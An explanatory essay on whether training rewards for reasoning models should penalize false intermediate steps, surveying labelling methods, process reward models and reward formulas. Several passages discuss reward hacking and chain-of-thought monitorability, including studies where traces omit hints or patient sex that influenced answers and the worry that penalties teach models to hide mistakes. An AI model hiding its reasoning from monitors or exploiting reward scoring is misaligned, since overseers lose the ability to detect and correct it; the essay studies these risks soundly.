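# Should training penalize false intermediate claims in a model's reasoning?

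## Reasoning traces, rewards and the question at issue

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. In this working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, the model splits the problem up, tries an approach, checks it and often changes course. The trace can run to many thousands of words. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The grader can score only the answer, or it can score the working as well. If it scores the working, it needs a policy on false steps, and the right policy is not obvious for cases where the model corrects a mistake and still reaches the right answer.

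A small counting problem shows the difficulty. How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6? Suppose a model writes:

1. There are 25 multiples of 4.
2. There are 16 multiples of 6.
3. So 41.
4. Wait, that counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice.
5. So 33.

The answer is right. The eight multiples of 12 from 12 to 96 are divisible by both numbers, so adding 25 and 16 counts them twice. Subtracting the 8 duplicates from 41 gives 33. But step 3 is false. It is an intermediate claim, meaning a statement before the final answer that can be true or false. Step 4 is a self-correction, in which the model finds and fixes an earlier error in the same trace.

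Now suppose that step 3 had read "perhaps 41; check for overlap". The same number turns up in the same place and the model reaches the same answer, but it no longer asserts anything false. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for the first false step in model solutions to hard physics questions, and their labelling rule draws its line just here. Proposing an approach, testing it and dropping it does not count as an error. A false claim made along the way does. Under a penalty that followed this rule, "so 41" would cost the model reward and "perhaps 41; check for overlap" would be free. (In their pilot study, exploratory reasoning caused more disagreement among the annotators than anything else.)

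### How a reward changes the model

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including both the trace and the answer. In the training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each question. A simple program rewarded each rollout for a correct final answer and for putting the trace and the answer in the required format. The reward for R1-Zero, the company's first reasoning model, did not depend on what the trace contained.

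Training needs to know whether a rollout did better or worse than the model usually does on that question. The quantity that captures this is the advantage, which in its plainest form is the reward minus the average reward of the group:

A = r − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)

If 12 of the 16 rollouts on the counting problem end in 33 and earn a reward of 1, while the other four earn 0, the mean reward is 0.75. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. As *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains, DeepSeek's algorithm makes rollouts that score above the mean more likely and those that score below it less likely. DeepSeek also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the advantages to about +0.58 and −1.73. This affects the size of the updates but not their direction. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One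 Number* (2026) treats the version without this division as a separate training rule, and that version is easier to reason about.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a verifier finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward depends on the steps. The scorer gives each step t a score r_t based on the problem and the steps so far, and the reward is the sum of those scores. The scorer is often a trained model, called a process reward model. With one point for a true step and minus one for a false step, the five-step trace above earns 3, while five true steps would earn 5. Under an outcome reward, the trace earns the same as a flawless one, and training reinforces step 3 as much as step 1. The textbook considers this the main weakness of outcome rewards, since they don't show which step led to success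 or failure. Process rewards are more informative but cost more to collect, and a badly specified one is easier to exploit.

Rewarding steps predates today's reasoning models. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented it as good for both accuracy and safety, because it trains the model to produce working that people endorse. The best-known recipes for reasoning models that followed mainly rewarded correct answers instead. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out that this was true of both DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its contemporary Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek said it avoided rewarding steps partly because of the expense and partly because of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

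*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), however, does penalize false steps inside correct solutions. Each correct thought in a correct solution earns +r and each incorrect thought earns −r, so step 3 would lose reward even though the final answer of 33 is correct. The size of r is a constant multiplied by the model's average accuracy on that problem. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, r is 0.75 of the constant; if only one does, it is about 0.06. The penalty is therefore small on hard problems, which leaves room for trial and error, and grows as the model learns to solve them reliably.

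### Correct, valid, faithful and monitorable

People arguing about step 3 tend to switch between four properties one might want in a model's output. The answer can be correct, and the trace can be valid, faithful or monitorable. The table gives invented variations on the counting problem, each of which has one of these properties and lacks the other three.

| Property | What it requires | A case with this property alone |
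|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The final answer is right | The model recalls 33 from memory and makes up the working "25 multiples of 4, 8 multiples of 6, total 33". A monitor looking for memorized answers notices nothing |
| Valid trace | The steps are true and together derive the problem's answer | The working arrives soundly at 33, but the model submits 32 because of a hint in the prompt. The trace omits the hint, so a monitor looking for its influence finds none |
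| Faithful trace | The trace reflects the computation that produced the answer | The model really does add 25 and 16, writes that down and answers 41. A monitor checking for errors overlooks the overlap too |
| Monitorable trace | An overseer can detect some chosen property of the model's behaviour by reading it | The model guesses 50 and writes "25 + 16 = 50" to fit. A monitor asked whether the answer is wrong catches it at once |

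Models reach correct answers through invalid traces often enough to measure. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a synthetic set of school-style word problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which, so that a program can check each step. They trained small models only on valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on traces taken from other problems. Those models still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mostly short ones, without producing a single valid trace. The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards (124 million parameters), so the percentages should not carry over to large ones.

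The physics data of Yeadon and colleagues come from much stronger systems (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Of 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those 154 contained a false step. Eight of the false steps sat in an exploratory branch or were errors that the model openly repaired, like step 3. Seven were side remarks, and another seven were slips in numbers or algebra too small to affect the result. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. In one of them, the model had to say which way a resonance frequency moves when a violin has a mute on its bridge. It said "down", which happened to be right, but it argued from a fall in amplitude, not frequency. The models were asked to write these solutions in numbered steps, so raw traces may well be messier. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in traces from nemotron-3-super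 on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The panel flagged about one defect per trace where the answer was right and nearly five where it was wrong, though its flags are weaker evidence than an expert's labels.

Faithfulness is different from truth. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful when it reflects the information that the model relied on, and they suggest testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A trace can pass this test and still be wrong, because the model may have relied on a mistake. If the model in the counting problem arrived at 41 before it noticed the overlap, the trace with the false step is faithful, and a tidied version that went straight to 33 would be less so. An invalid trace does not prove unfaithfulness either. Puduppully and colleagues note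 that their experiments do not measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer.

Monitorability depends on who is reading the trace and what they are looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, define it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of the model's behavior. They gave models a difficult diagnosis task and kept the cases in which a model could not have reached the right diagnosis without its trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of those correct responses, but the traces almost never mentioned it. So a trace can be necessary for a correct diagnosis and still leave out something an overseer would want to know.

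*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found evidence of one without the other in practice. In a study of security flaws in code, they altered an internal signal associated with one of the model's stated reasoning steps, and some of its verdicts changed, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation. Yet a jury of language models that had the code, the trace and the reference answer graded the analyses less accurately than a rule that always gave the most common grade. In another study, a monitor could tell which answers had changed under the influence of a hint, although the faithfulness of the traces remained unverified. This is thin evidence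 for the value of traces, because a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well.

### The case for penalizing step 3, and the case against

The first argument for a penalty is that a false step can mislead the people and programs that use a trace. Someone who stops reading at step 3 comes away with the wrong number. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) might order 41 of something before it reaches step 4. Nwadike and colleagues make the general point that where people use traces for debugging or teaching, or tools act on them, one wrong step can do harm even if the final answer is correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) recommended feedback on the process for settings where errors in the working matter in themselves.

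The model produces each new step with everything before it as input, so an error can affect the steps that follow. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), who trained models to score steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, wrote that a single logical error can derail a long solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed solutions and asked them to check the drafts and then solve the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On a set of 2025 competition problems, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, but that of the stronger GPT-5 only from 88% to 82%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not eliminate the effect, and in a number puzzle their new attempts still resembled the bad draft in structure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in long tasks,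 where models became more likely to err after seeing their own past errors. Neither experiment quite matches step 3, a single slip within one trace that the next line repairs. But on this view the repair was partly luck, and a training method that gives "so 41" the same credit as a true step teaches the model a bad habit.

The argument against penalizing false intermediate claims is that the trace is where a model should make its mistakes, because they can be seen there. If the model writes down a number in step 3, it can check that number in step 4. A model that is no longer free to write down a first attempt may also lose the chance to check it. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's account of its o1 model, credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to recognize and correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one fails. DeepSeek's report has a well-known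 example of similar behaviour. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the beginning. The published lines before the interruption are all true, so the model was rechecking sound work, at least as far as the excerpt shows. A model that habitually doubts its own steps will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong, and it needs to have written those steps down to recheck them.

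The other half of the objection concerns oversight. A penalty on false steps can teach a model to make fewer mistakes or just to write fewer of them down, and only the first makes it safer to rely on. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a model must have "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form" for monitors to learn anything from its trace. The company was ruling out training the trace to comply with policies or please users, and did not mention factual correctness, so opponents of a step penalty are extending the argument when they apply it to false steps.

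Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) come closer to this question in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies. They observe that under a pure outcome reward, training shapes the trace only through its contribution to the answer, so the trace may contain things that a model would learn to keep out of its final output. They list rewarding valid reasoning steps among the kinds of direct pressure that might make a trace reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. They also think such pressure could make models reason in safer ways and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and they ask for more research on the trade-off.

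## How a step gets labelled false

Before training can penalize step 3, a labeller has to mark it as false. The labeller can be a person, a program or another model. It has to split the trace into steps, decide what kind of statement each step makes and label each one. Its choices at any of these stages can change whether "so 41" is labelled false.

### Steps, suppositions and inherited errors

Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line, so its solutions were easy to split into steps. Raw reasoning traces are messier. Many researchers split them at blank lines, but Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the First Error* that this breaks up connected thoughts and leaves too many steps to label. They had a language model divide the text again into larger, self-contained units. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*,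 He, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and grouped small steps into sections that each covered one sub-task, with an average of 16 sections per trace.

Larger units take less work to label, but the labels are less precise. In one trace that Yang and colleagues print, the model calculates two runners' speeds in a single step, one correctly and one incorrectly, and the whole step scores 0. If the last three steps of the counting problem formed one section ("So 41. Wait, that counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice. So 33"), penalizing that section for its error would also penalize the correction.

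The labeller also has to work out whether a step asserts anything. The model could have written: "Suppose no number up to 100 is divisible by both 4 and 6. Then the answer is 41. But 12 is divisible by both, so the supposition is wrong." This is a proof by contradiction, which assumes something in order to show that it can't be true. The number 41 appears again, but here it is correct, since the total really would be 41 if there were no overlap. A labeller that checked each sentence in isolation would flag the supposition and probably the 41 as well. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Read literally, this definition makes the supposition erroneous on both counts, because it is false and follows from nothing. A sensible annotator would let it pass, but a program would need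 an explicit exception. Guesses need an exception too, and a guess may differ from a claim only by the word "perhaps".

Some steps follow correctly from an earlier mistake. For example, an extra line after step 3 might read: "That leaves 59 divisible by neither." The subtraction is right (100 − 41 = 59), but the claim is false because the true number is 67. Researchers have no common rule for labelling such steps. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024), a system that breaks questions into smaller ones, looked for the first significant error and marked that step and everything after it as incorrect. Following Uesato and colleagues, they counted a step as a significant error if its reasoning was wrong or if the model could no longer reach the solution without revising it. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to mathematical proofs, but *BioPRM* (2026), which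 covers the steps of laboratory protocols, does not treat a later step as wrong just because an earlier one was.

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for models that correct themselves. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the error, or starts on a new and sound approach, counts as right. The table shows all of these conventions applied to the longer version of the counting problem.

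| Convention | "So 41" | "That leaves 59" | "Wait, that counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice" | "So 33" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (Lightman and colleagues) | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |
| Everything after the first error is wrong (*AutoPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| An earlier error does not automatically spread (*BioPRM*) | Wrong | Not automatically wrong | Right | Right |
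| Errors spread until something corrects them (Yang and colleagues) | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

The second convention labels the correct answer as wrong. This makes some sense for a finished solution, where an error normally goes uncorrected and invalidates every step that depends on it. But in a trace where the model writes "wait" and corrects an error, the rule would penalize the model for fixing its own mistake.

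### Human labels

The best-known human labels come from PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. They labelled a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, with only easily checked computations. They labelled it positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

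So a negative label does not quite mean "false", since a true statement could get one for being unreasonable in context. "Perhaps 41; check for overlap" would probably have been labelled neutral or positive, although the instructions could be read differently. Before the main round, the researchers tested annotators on 30 questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time, so they accepted some disagreement.

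In the counting problem, an annotator would mark steps 1 and 2 as positive and step 3 as negative. For about 95% of the dataset, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so steps 4 and 5 would have no label. The researchers did this to keep costs down and to make a cleaner comparison with labels based on the final answer. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

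A trace like this one would rarely have reached an annotator anyway. The researchers picked solutions with wrong answers that their current scorer rated highly, since these showed where the scorer was going wrong. Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer. A scorer can therefore learn a lot from the dataset about the first mistake in a failed solution, but very little about mistakes that a model goes on to repair.

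### Monte Carlo labels measure promise

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate them by sampling. To label step 3, they cut the trace off after "so 41", have a model continue from there K times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer. If that count is c, there are two common ways to turn it into a label:

soft label = c / K

hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

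Suppose K is 8 and six of the continuations account for the overlap and reach 33. Step 3 then gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, the maximum score, even though it is false. The hard label is especially lenient. If each continuation had only a one-in-four chance of recovering, at least one of the eight would still succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). With 16 continuations this rises to 99%, so more sampling makes the hard label less likely to mark the step as false.

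The count measures how likely a particular model is to succeed from a given step, so a true step can also be labelled false. "There are 25 multiples of 4" is true, but if the model that continues from it is too weak to finish the problem, the step gets a 0. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human ones in PRM800K, using seven different models to write the continuations. The two kinds of label agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Using a bigger model did not reliably help. Agreement was 63% with a 32-billion-parameter model, slightly lower than with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. A stronger model fails less often after a true step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a false one.

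Yang and colleagues had two models of similar size, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, label the same 1,000 solutions in this way. They gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. The truth of "so 41" can't depend on which model happens to continue from it. For the other 21% of steps, then, one of the two labels must be wrong if the labels are supposed to track truth. (They are expensive as well. Labelling about a million steps took some 23,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.)

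One refinement, in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), compares the success rate after each step with the rate before it. If all eight continuations succeed after step 2 and six succeed after step 3, the rate has dropped by a quarter, and the label depends on how large a drop the threshold allows. Human reviewers changed 46 of the 450 labels they checked, so they agreed with about 90%. That is much higher than 61% to 67% agreement, but the tasks were different, and the reviewers were correcting existing labels, which is likely to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. The method still judges a step by the chance of success, so a false step that the model always recovers from leaves that chance unchanged and is not penalized.

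### How trained scorers treat a corrected mistake

Labels like these are mostly used to train process reward models, and the trained scorer may be harsher or more lenient than its labels. Yang and colleagues tested three scorers on two sets of solutions, all with the right final answer. In the first set, every step was right. In the second, each solution contained an error that the model then corrected. The table gives the share of solutions each scorer accepted as correct.

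| Scorer | Every step right | Error made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 98% | 88% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |

In the middle row, Math-Shepherd's scorer rejected 73% of the solutions with a repaired error. This is surprising at first because its training labels come from Monte Carlo sampling, which should tolerate errors that a model can recover from. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in the data. Older scorers were trained on short solutions by models that seldom corrected themselves, where one bad step usually led to another, but the scorers are now used on traces that don't follow this pattern.

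Whether the drop is a fault depends on what the scorer is for. The test counts a solution as correct if it ends correctly, so a scorer that flags every false step will necessarily do badly on it. Someone who wants the model penalized for step 3 might be happy with a scorer that gives such traces a lower score. But rejecting the whole solution goes much further, because it treats a model that caught its mistake the same as one that never did.

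Yang and colleagues trained their own scorer on labels that follow the propagation and cessation rules. It identified correct steps more accurately than the other scorers, with an F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.83, against 0.77 for the next best. Labelling the steps after the first error added little, however. A scorer trained on the same solutions, with the labels cut off at the first error, did almost as well at picking the best of 64 attempts. It scored 78.0% against 79.2% on a standard set of 500 problems, and 20.0% against 23.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difference of one problem out of 30.

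### Language models and proof checkers as labellers

To produce those labels, Yang and colleagues gave a language model the problem, the correct answer and the divided trace, and asked for a score of 0 or 1 and a short reason for each step. In one example, the model being graded has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5 it divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using the wrong figure. At step 8 the model rechecks its calculations, inverts the same division, and declares everything correct. At step 9 it finally notices that 0.625 can't be right and fixes the ranking. The judge, OpenAI's o1, gives 0 to steps 5 to 8, including the failed recheck, and 1 to the rest.

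The quality of such labels depends heavily on the judge. When people reviewed the judges' scores and reasons, they approved 96.3% of o1's, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. These models are old, and reading the judge's reasons before deciding whether to agree may have swayed the reviewers.

Judges also do better on some questions than on others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for documents before answering, and uses the open model QwQ-32B to label their steps. On a sample of 50 traces, QwQ-32B's labels matched the research team's 84% of the time. A frontier model that audited the labels agreed with them closely on steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but very little on steps of pure reasoning (0.12). The reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and the judge was deciding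 whether each one added "new useful information", not whether it was true. Checking a step such as "so 41" is easier. But a labelling scheme that mixes truth with usefulness, as PRM800K's does, introduces some of the same subjectivity.

Using a mechanical checker seems to remove judgement from the labelling. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean, without seeing whether the formal version works. Lean then checks the formal steps. Prose steps before the first failure are labelled right, and the step that fails and all later ones are labelled wrong. The dataset contains 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps, none of them labelled by hand.

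Lean checks a formal translation of each step, which can fail because the model chose the wrong command even when the mathematics is fine. The pipeline uses a second model to separate these failures from mathematical errors, but when Claude Opus 5 reviewed 47 proofs that the pipeline had marked as wrong, it found no error in 20 of them. The researchers then removed every proof whose first failure looked like a formalization problem. In the two most common categories that remained, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps in each to be sound. These are one model's judgments on a small sample, but if they are roughly right, a good share of the steps that the checker labels false are sound.

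By convention, an unfinished proof counts as wrong at its last step. One proof breaks off after the line "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i", so that line gets a negative label, even though it is a definition and can't be false. In the counting problem, Lean would reject a proof that the count is 41, and steps 4 and 5 would then be wrong by convention, although Lean could easily confirm 33. Such checkers, including the program that Puduppully and colleagues ran on synthetic word problems, also need a formal version of whatever they check, and most reasoning outside mathematics and code doesn't have one.

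### Two ways to handle a corrected error

Xie and colleagues want to keep Monte Carlo sampling but make it track truth. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, a language model checks whether some later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. Take the six successful continuations from "so 41". If all six got to 33 by pointing out the overlap, c falls from 6 to 0, and so do both the soft and the hard label. (A continuation that quietly started again by another method, without mentioning the 41, would presumably still count as a success.)

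This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. It doesn't help with true steps that score badly because the model fails later. For those, Xie and colleagues train a scorer on the corrected labels, replace any label that differs sharply from the scorer's estimate, and train again. They tested the result on ProcessBench, where a scorer has to find the first error in a written solution or confirm there is none. The average score was 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after retraining. The second stage assumes that when the scorer and the label disagree, the label is usually wrong. That is reasonable only if the first stage has removed most of the bad labels.

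Plain Monte Carlo labelling counts step 3 as correct because the model can recover from it, while relabelling marks it as wrong in exactly the cases where the model noticed the mistake. A penalty based on the corrected labels would be closer to a penalty on falsehood, and would fall more heavily on traces that contain self-corrections.

Jia and colleagues also object to Monte Carlo labels, but do without step labels entirely. Their scorer estimates a probability p_t that the trace contains an error by step t, then combines these estimates into a single figure for the whole trace:

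p̂ = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

The points where the scorer assigns the highest probability of an error get the most weight, and a smaller α gives them even more. Training pushes p̂ towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. The method assumes that once a trace contains an error, it stays wrong. On ProcessBench, the method averaged 40.2, against 27.8 for a scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels from the same data.

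Our counting problem violates the assumption. By the weakest-link principle, the trace is wrong from step 3 onwards, but its answer is right, so in training the trace counts as error-free. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To measure its effect, they replaced a fifth of the correct traces in one training set with traces that contained errors but were still labelled "correct". The scorer's average fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. So some mislabelled traces do little harm to the scorer, though the experiment doesn't show how the scorer would rate a mistake that the model later corrects.

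For that case they sketch a different approach in an appendix, which represents the reasoning as a graph instead of a list of steps. Each node is a premise or conclusion, and arrows show which nodes each conclusion was derived from. A self-correction can delete nodes. After step 3, the graph has arrows from 25 and 16 to a false total of 41. Step 4 removes the 41 and adds the 8 duplicates, and step 5 derives 33 from the remaining nodes. The scorer evaluates only the current graph, which contains an error after step 3 and none after step 4. The scorer can then judge each step by how it changes the graph, so it counts step 4 as an improvement after step 3 made the graph worse, and the finished trace contains no errors.

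This fits the example better than any of the conventions in the first table, because it can penalize the mistake, credit the repair, and leave the rest of the trace alone. But it is only a proposal, and Jia and colleagues ran no experiment on it. A person or program would still have to turn a rambling trace into a graph and decide which claims each "wait" retracts. Suppositions would also need special treatment, since the definition of an error again covers any factually false node.

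### Finding errors in long traces

Early in 2025, He et al. tested how well models can find errors in long reasoning traces. They collected 1,236 traces from reasoning models, averaging about 4,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and had people with postgraduate degrees mark the sections that contained errors. The best model at finding those sections, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8%. Reasoning models were no better at this than other models. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on those of other models, which counts against any scheme in which a model labels its own steps.

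Yang and colleagues report a higher figure for o1, 96.3%, but it measures something different. It covers all steps, including the many true ones that are easy to approve, while the lower figure depends only on how well the model finds errors. Their judge was also given the correct answer.

Current models are far stronger. In results that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published in October 2026, covering 200 proofs, Claude Opus 5 labelled every step of a proof correctly 80.3% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 78.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 75.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 71.7%. In one set of runs, all four failed on the same 26 proofs. Some of these failures are disagreements over convention, like the unfinished proof above, so the models are probably better at finding mistakes than their scores suggest. However, the texts are finished proofs averaging about 14 steps, without the guesses, dead ends and retractions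 that make raw traces hard to label.

Small error rates add up over a long trace. In Yang and colleagues' data, traces on AIME problems averaged about 26 steps. If a judge labels each step correctly 96.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it will label all 26 correctly in about 38% of traces. In the other 62%, it will mislabel at least one step. Since most steps in a successful trace are true, the mislabelled step will often be a true one, and the model will lose reward for writing it.

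## How a step penalty changes what the model learns

Suppose the labels correctly mark "so 41" as false and the other four steps of the trace as true. The developer still has to turn those labels into a reward. Depending on the formula, training can make the self-correcting trace more or less likely, and it can penalize the false step alone or the whole trace.

### Four rollouts, four rewards

Imagine that the model attempts the counting problem four times.

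- **A** reaches 33 in five steps, all of them true.
- **B** is the self-correcting trace. Four of its five steps are true, and it also ends in 33.
- **C** writes the first three steps of B and stops at 41, so two of its three steps are true.
- **D** miscounts the multiples of 4, miscounts the multiples of 6 and adds them up to a wrong total. Every step is false.

Let s_t be 1 if step t is true and 0 if it is false. Let T be the number of steps, and let o be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight w sets how much the steps count relative to the answer. Here are four possible rewards:

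Outcome only: R = o

Average: R = (1 − w)·o + w·(s₁ + … + s_T)/T

Minimum: R = (1 − w)·o + w·min(s₁, …, s_T)

All steps: R = o·s₁·s₂·…·s_T

The table gives each rollout's reward, with its advantage (the reward minus the group's mean) in brackets. The steps and the answer have equal weight (w = 0.5).

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |
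| Average | 1 (+0.44) | 0.90 (+0.34) | 0.33 (−0.225) | 0 (−0.56) |
| Minimum | 1 (+0.625) | 0.50 (+0.125) | 0 (−0.375) | 0 (−0.375) |
| All steps | 1 (+0.75) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |

Under both the average and the minimum, B scores below A but above the group's mean, so training makes B more likely. Only the all-steps rule makes B less likely, and it does so by the same amount as for C and D, so a model that catches its mistake does no better than one that never notices it.

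B's advantage in this group also depends on w, the weight given to the steps. Under the minimum rule, the advantage is 0.5 − 0.75w, which is negative when w is above two-thirds. Under the average rule, it is about 0.5 − 0.32w, which is positive at any weight.

These signs also depend on the other rollouts. If the other three were all like A, B would fall below the mean under every rule that scores steps, by 0.075 for the average, 0.375 for the minimum and 0.75 for the all-steps rule. Outcome reward would leave the model unchanged, since all four rollouts would earn 1. Training makes such groups more common because it makes C and D rarer. So under the average and minimum rules, self-correction would probably become more common at first, then less common on problems the model can solve cleanly. On problems where the model never writes a flawless trace, B remains the best rollout and keeps becoming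 more common relative to C and D. The all-steps rule gives every rollout 0 on those problems, so the model learns nothing from them.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, exaggerates small penalties. In the group with three flawless rollouts, B's advantage becomes −1.73 for all three of its shortfalls. A mild penalty for false steps may therefore become severe on easy problems.

Rewarding good working has the same effect as penalizing false steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right one, and up to 1 more if the working is also good. If "good" means free of false steps and earns the full bonus, our four rollouts would earn 2, 1, 0 and 0. These rewards are double those under the minimum rule, so B again ranks between A and the failures. Their models judged which of two responses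 was better and wrote a critique to justify the verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often guess the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its right verdicts, whereas such mismatches were very rare in mathematics. The bonus improved both of the models they trained, so rewarding good working may help more where a model can easily guess the answer.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version of the all-steps rule. Its scorer estimates h_t, the probability that the trace goes wrong at step t given that it was sound until then. "Going wrong" means reaching a point from which the model can no longer get the right answer. The score for the whole trace is the product of the terms (1 − h_t), so one high h_t is enough to make it low. If the scorer put h₃ at 0.9 for "so 41", B's score could not rise above 0.1, whatever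 came next. But the scorer learns to keep every h_t low in any trace that ends correctly, as B's does, so it would not treat step 3 as an error.

### Which steps bear the cost

In the table above, each rollout has a single advantage that applies to all its text. When the all-steps rule penalizes B, it makes "There are 25 multiples of 4" and "Wait, that counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice" less likely along with "so 41". Outcome reward does the same to failed rollouts. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that a solution that is wrong only in its last step loses credit for its good steps too.

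The alternative is to give each step its own credit. In standard reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get 0. The table applies both methods to B, with +1 for a true step and −1 for a false one, before training subtracts any average.

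| Step in B | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 25 multiples of 4 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| There are 16 multiples of 6 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| So 41 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Wait, that counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| So 33 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The sum gives the false step positive credit because true steps follow it. The minimum gives the two true steps before the false one as much blame as the false one itself, and gives the correction no credit. The rationale for the minimum is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, while the later steps can't change the minimum. This reasoning fits a trace that stays wrong better than one that recovers.

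Still, using the minimum step score worked far better in training than summing the scores. Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a scorer built from the human labels in PRM800K. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for outcome reward alone. It reached 53.3 when the researchers also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems.

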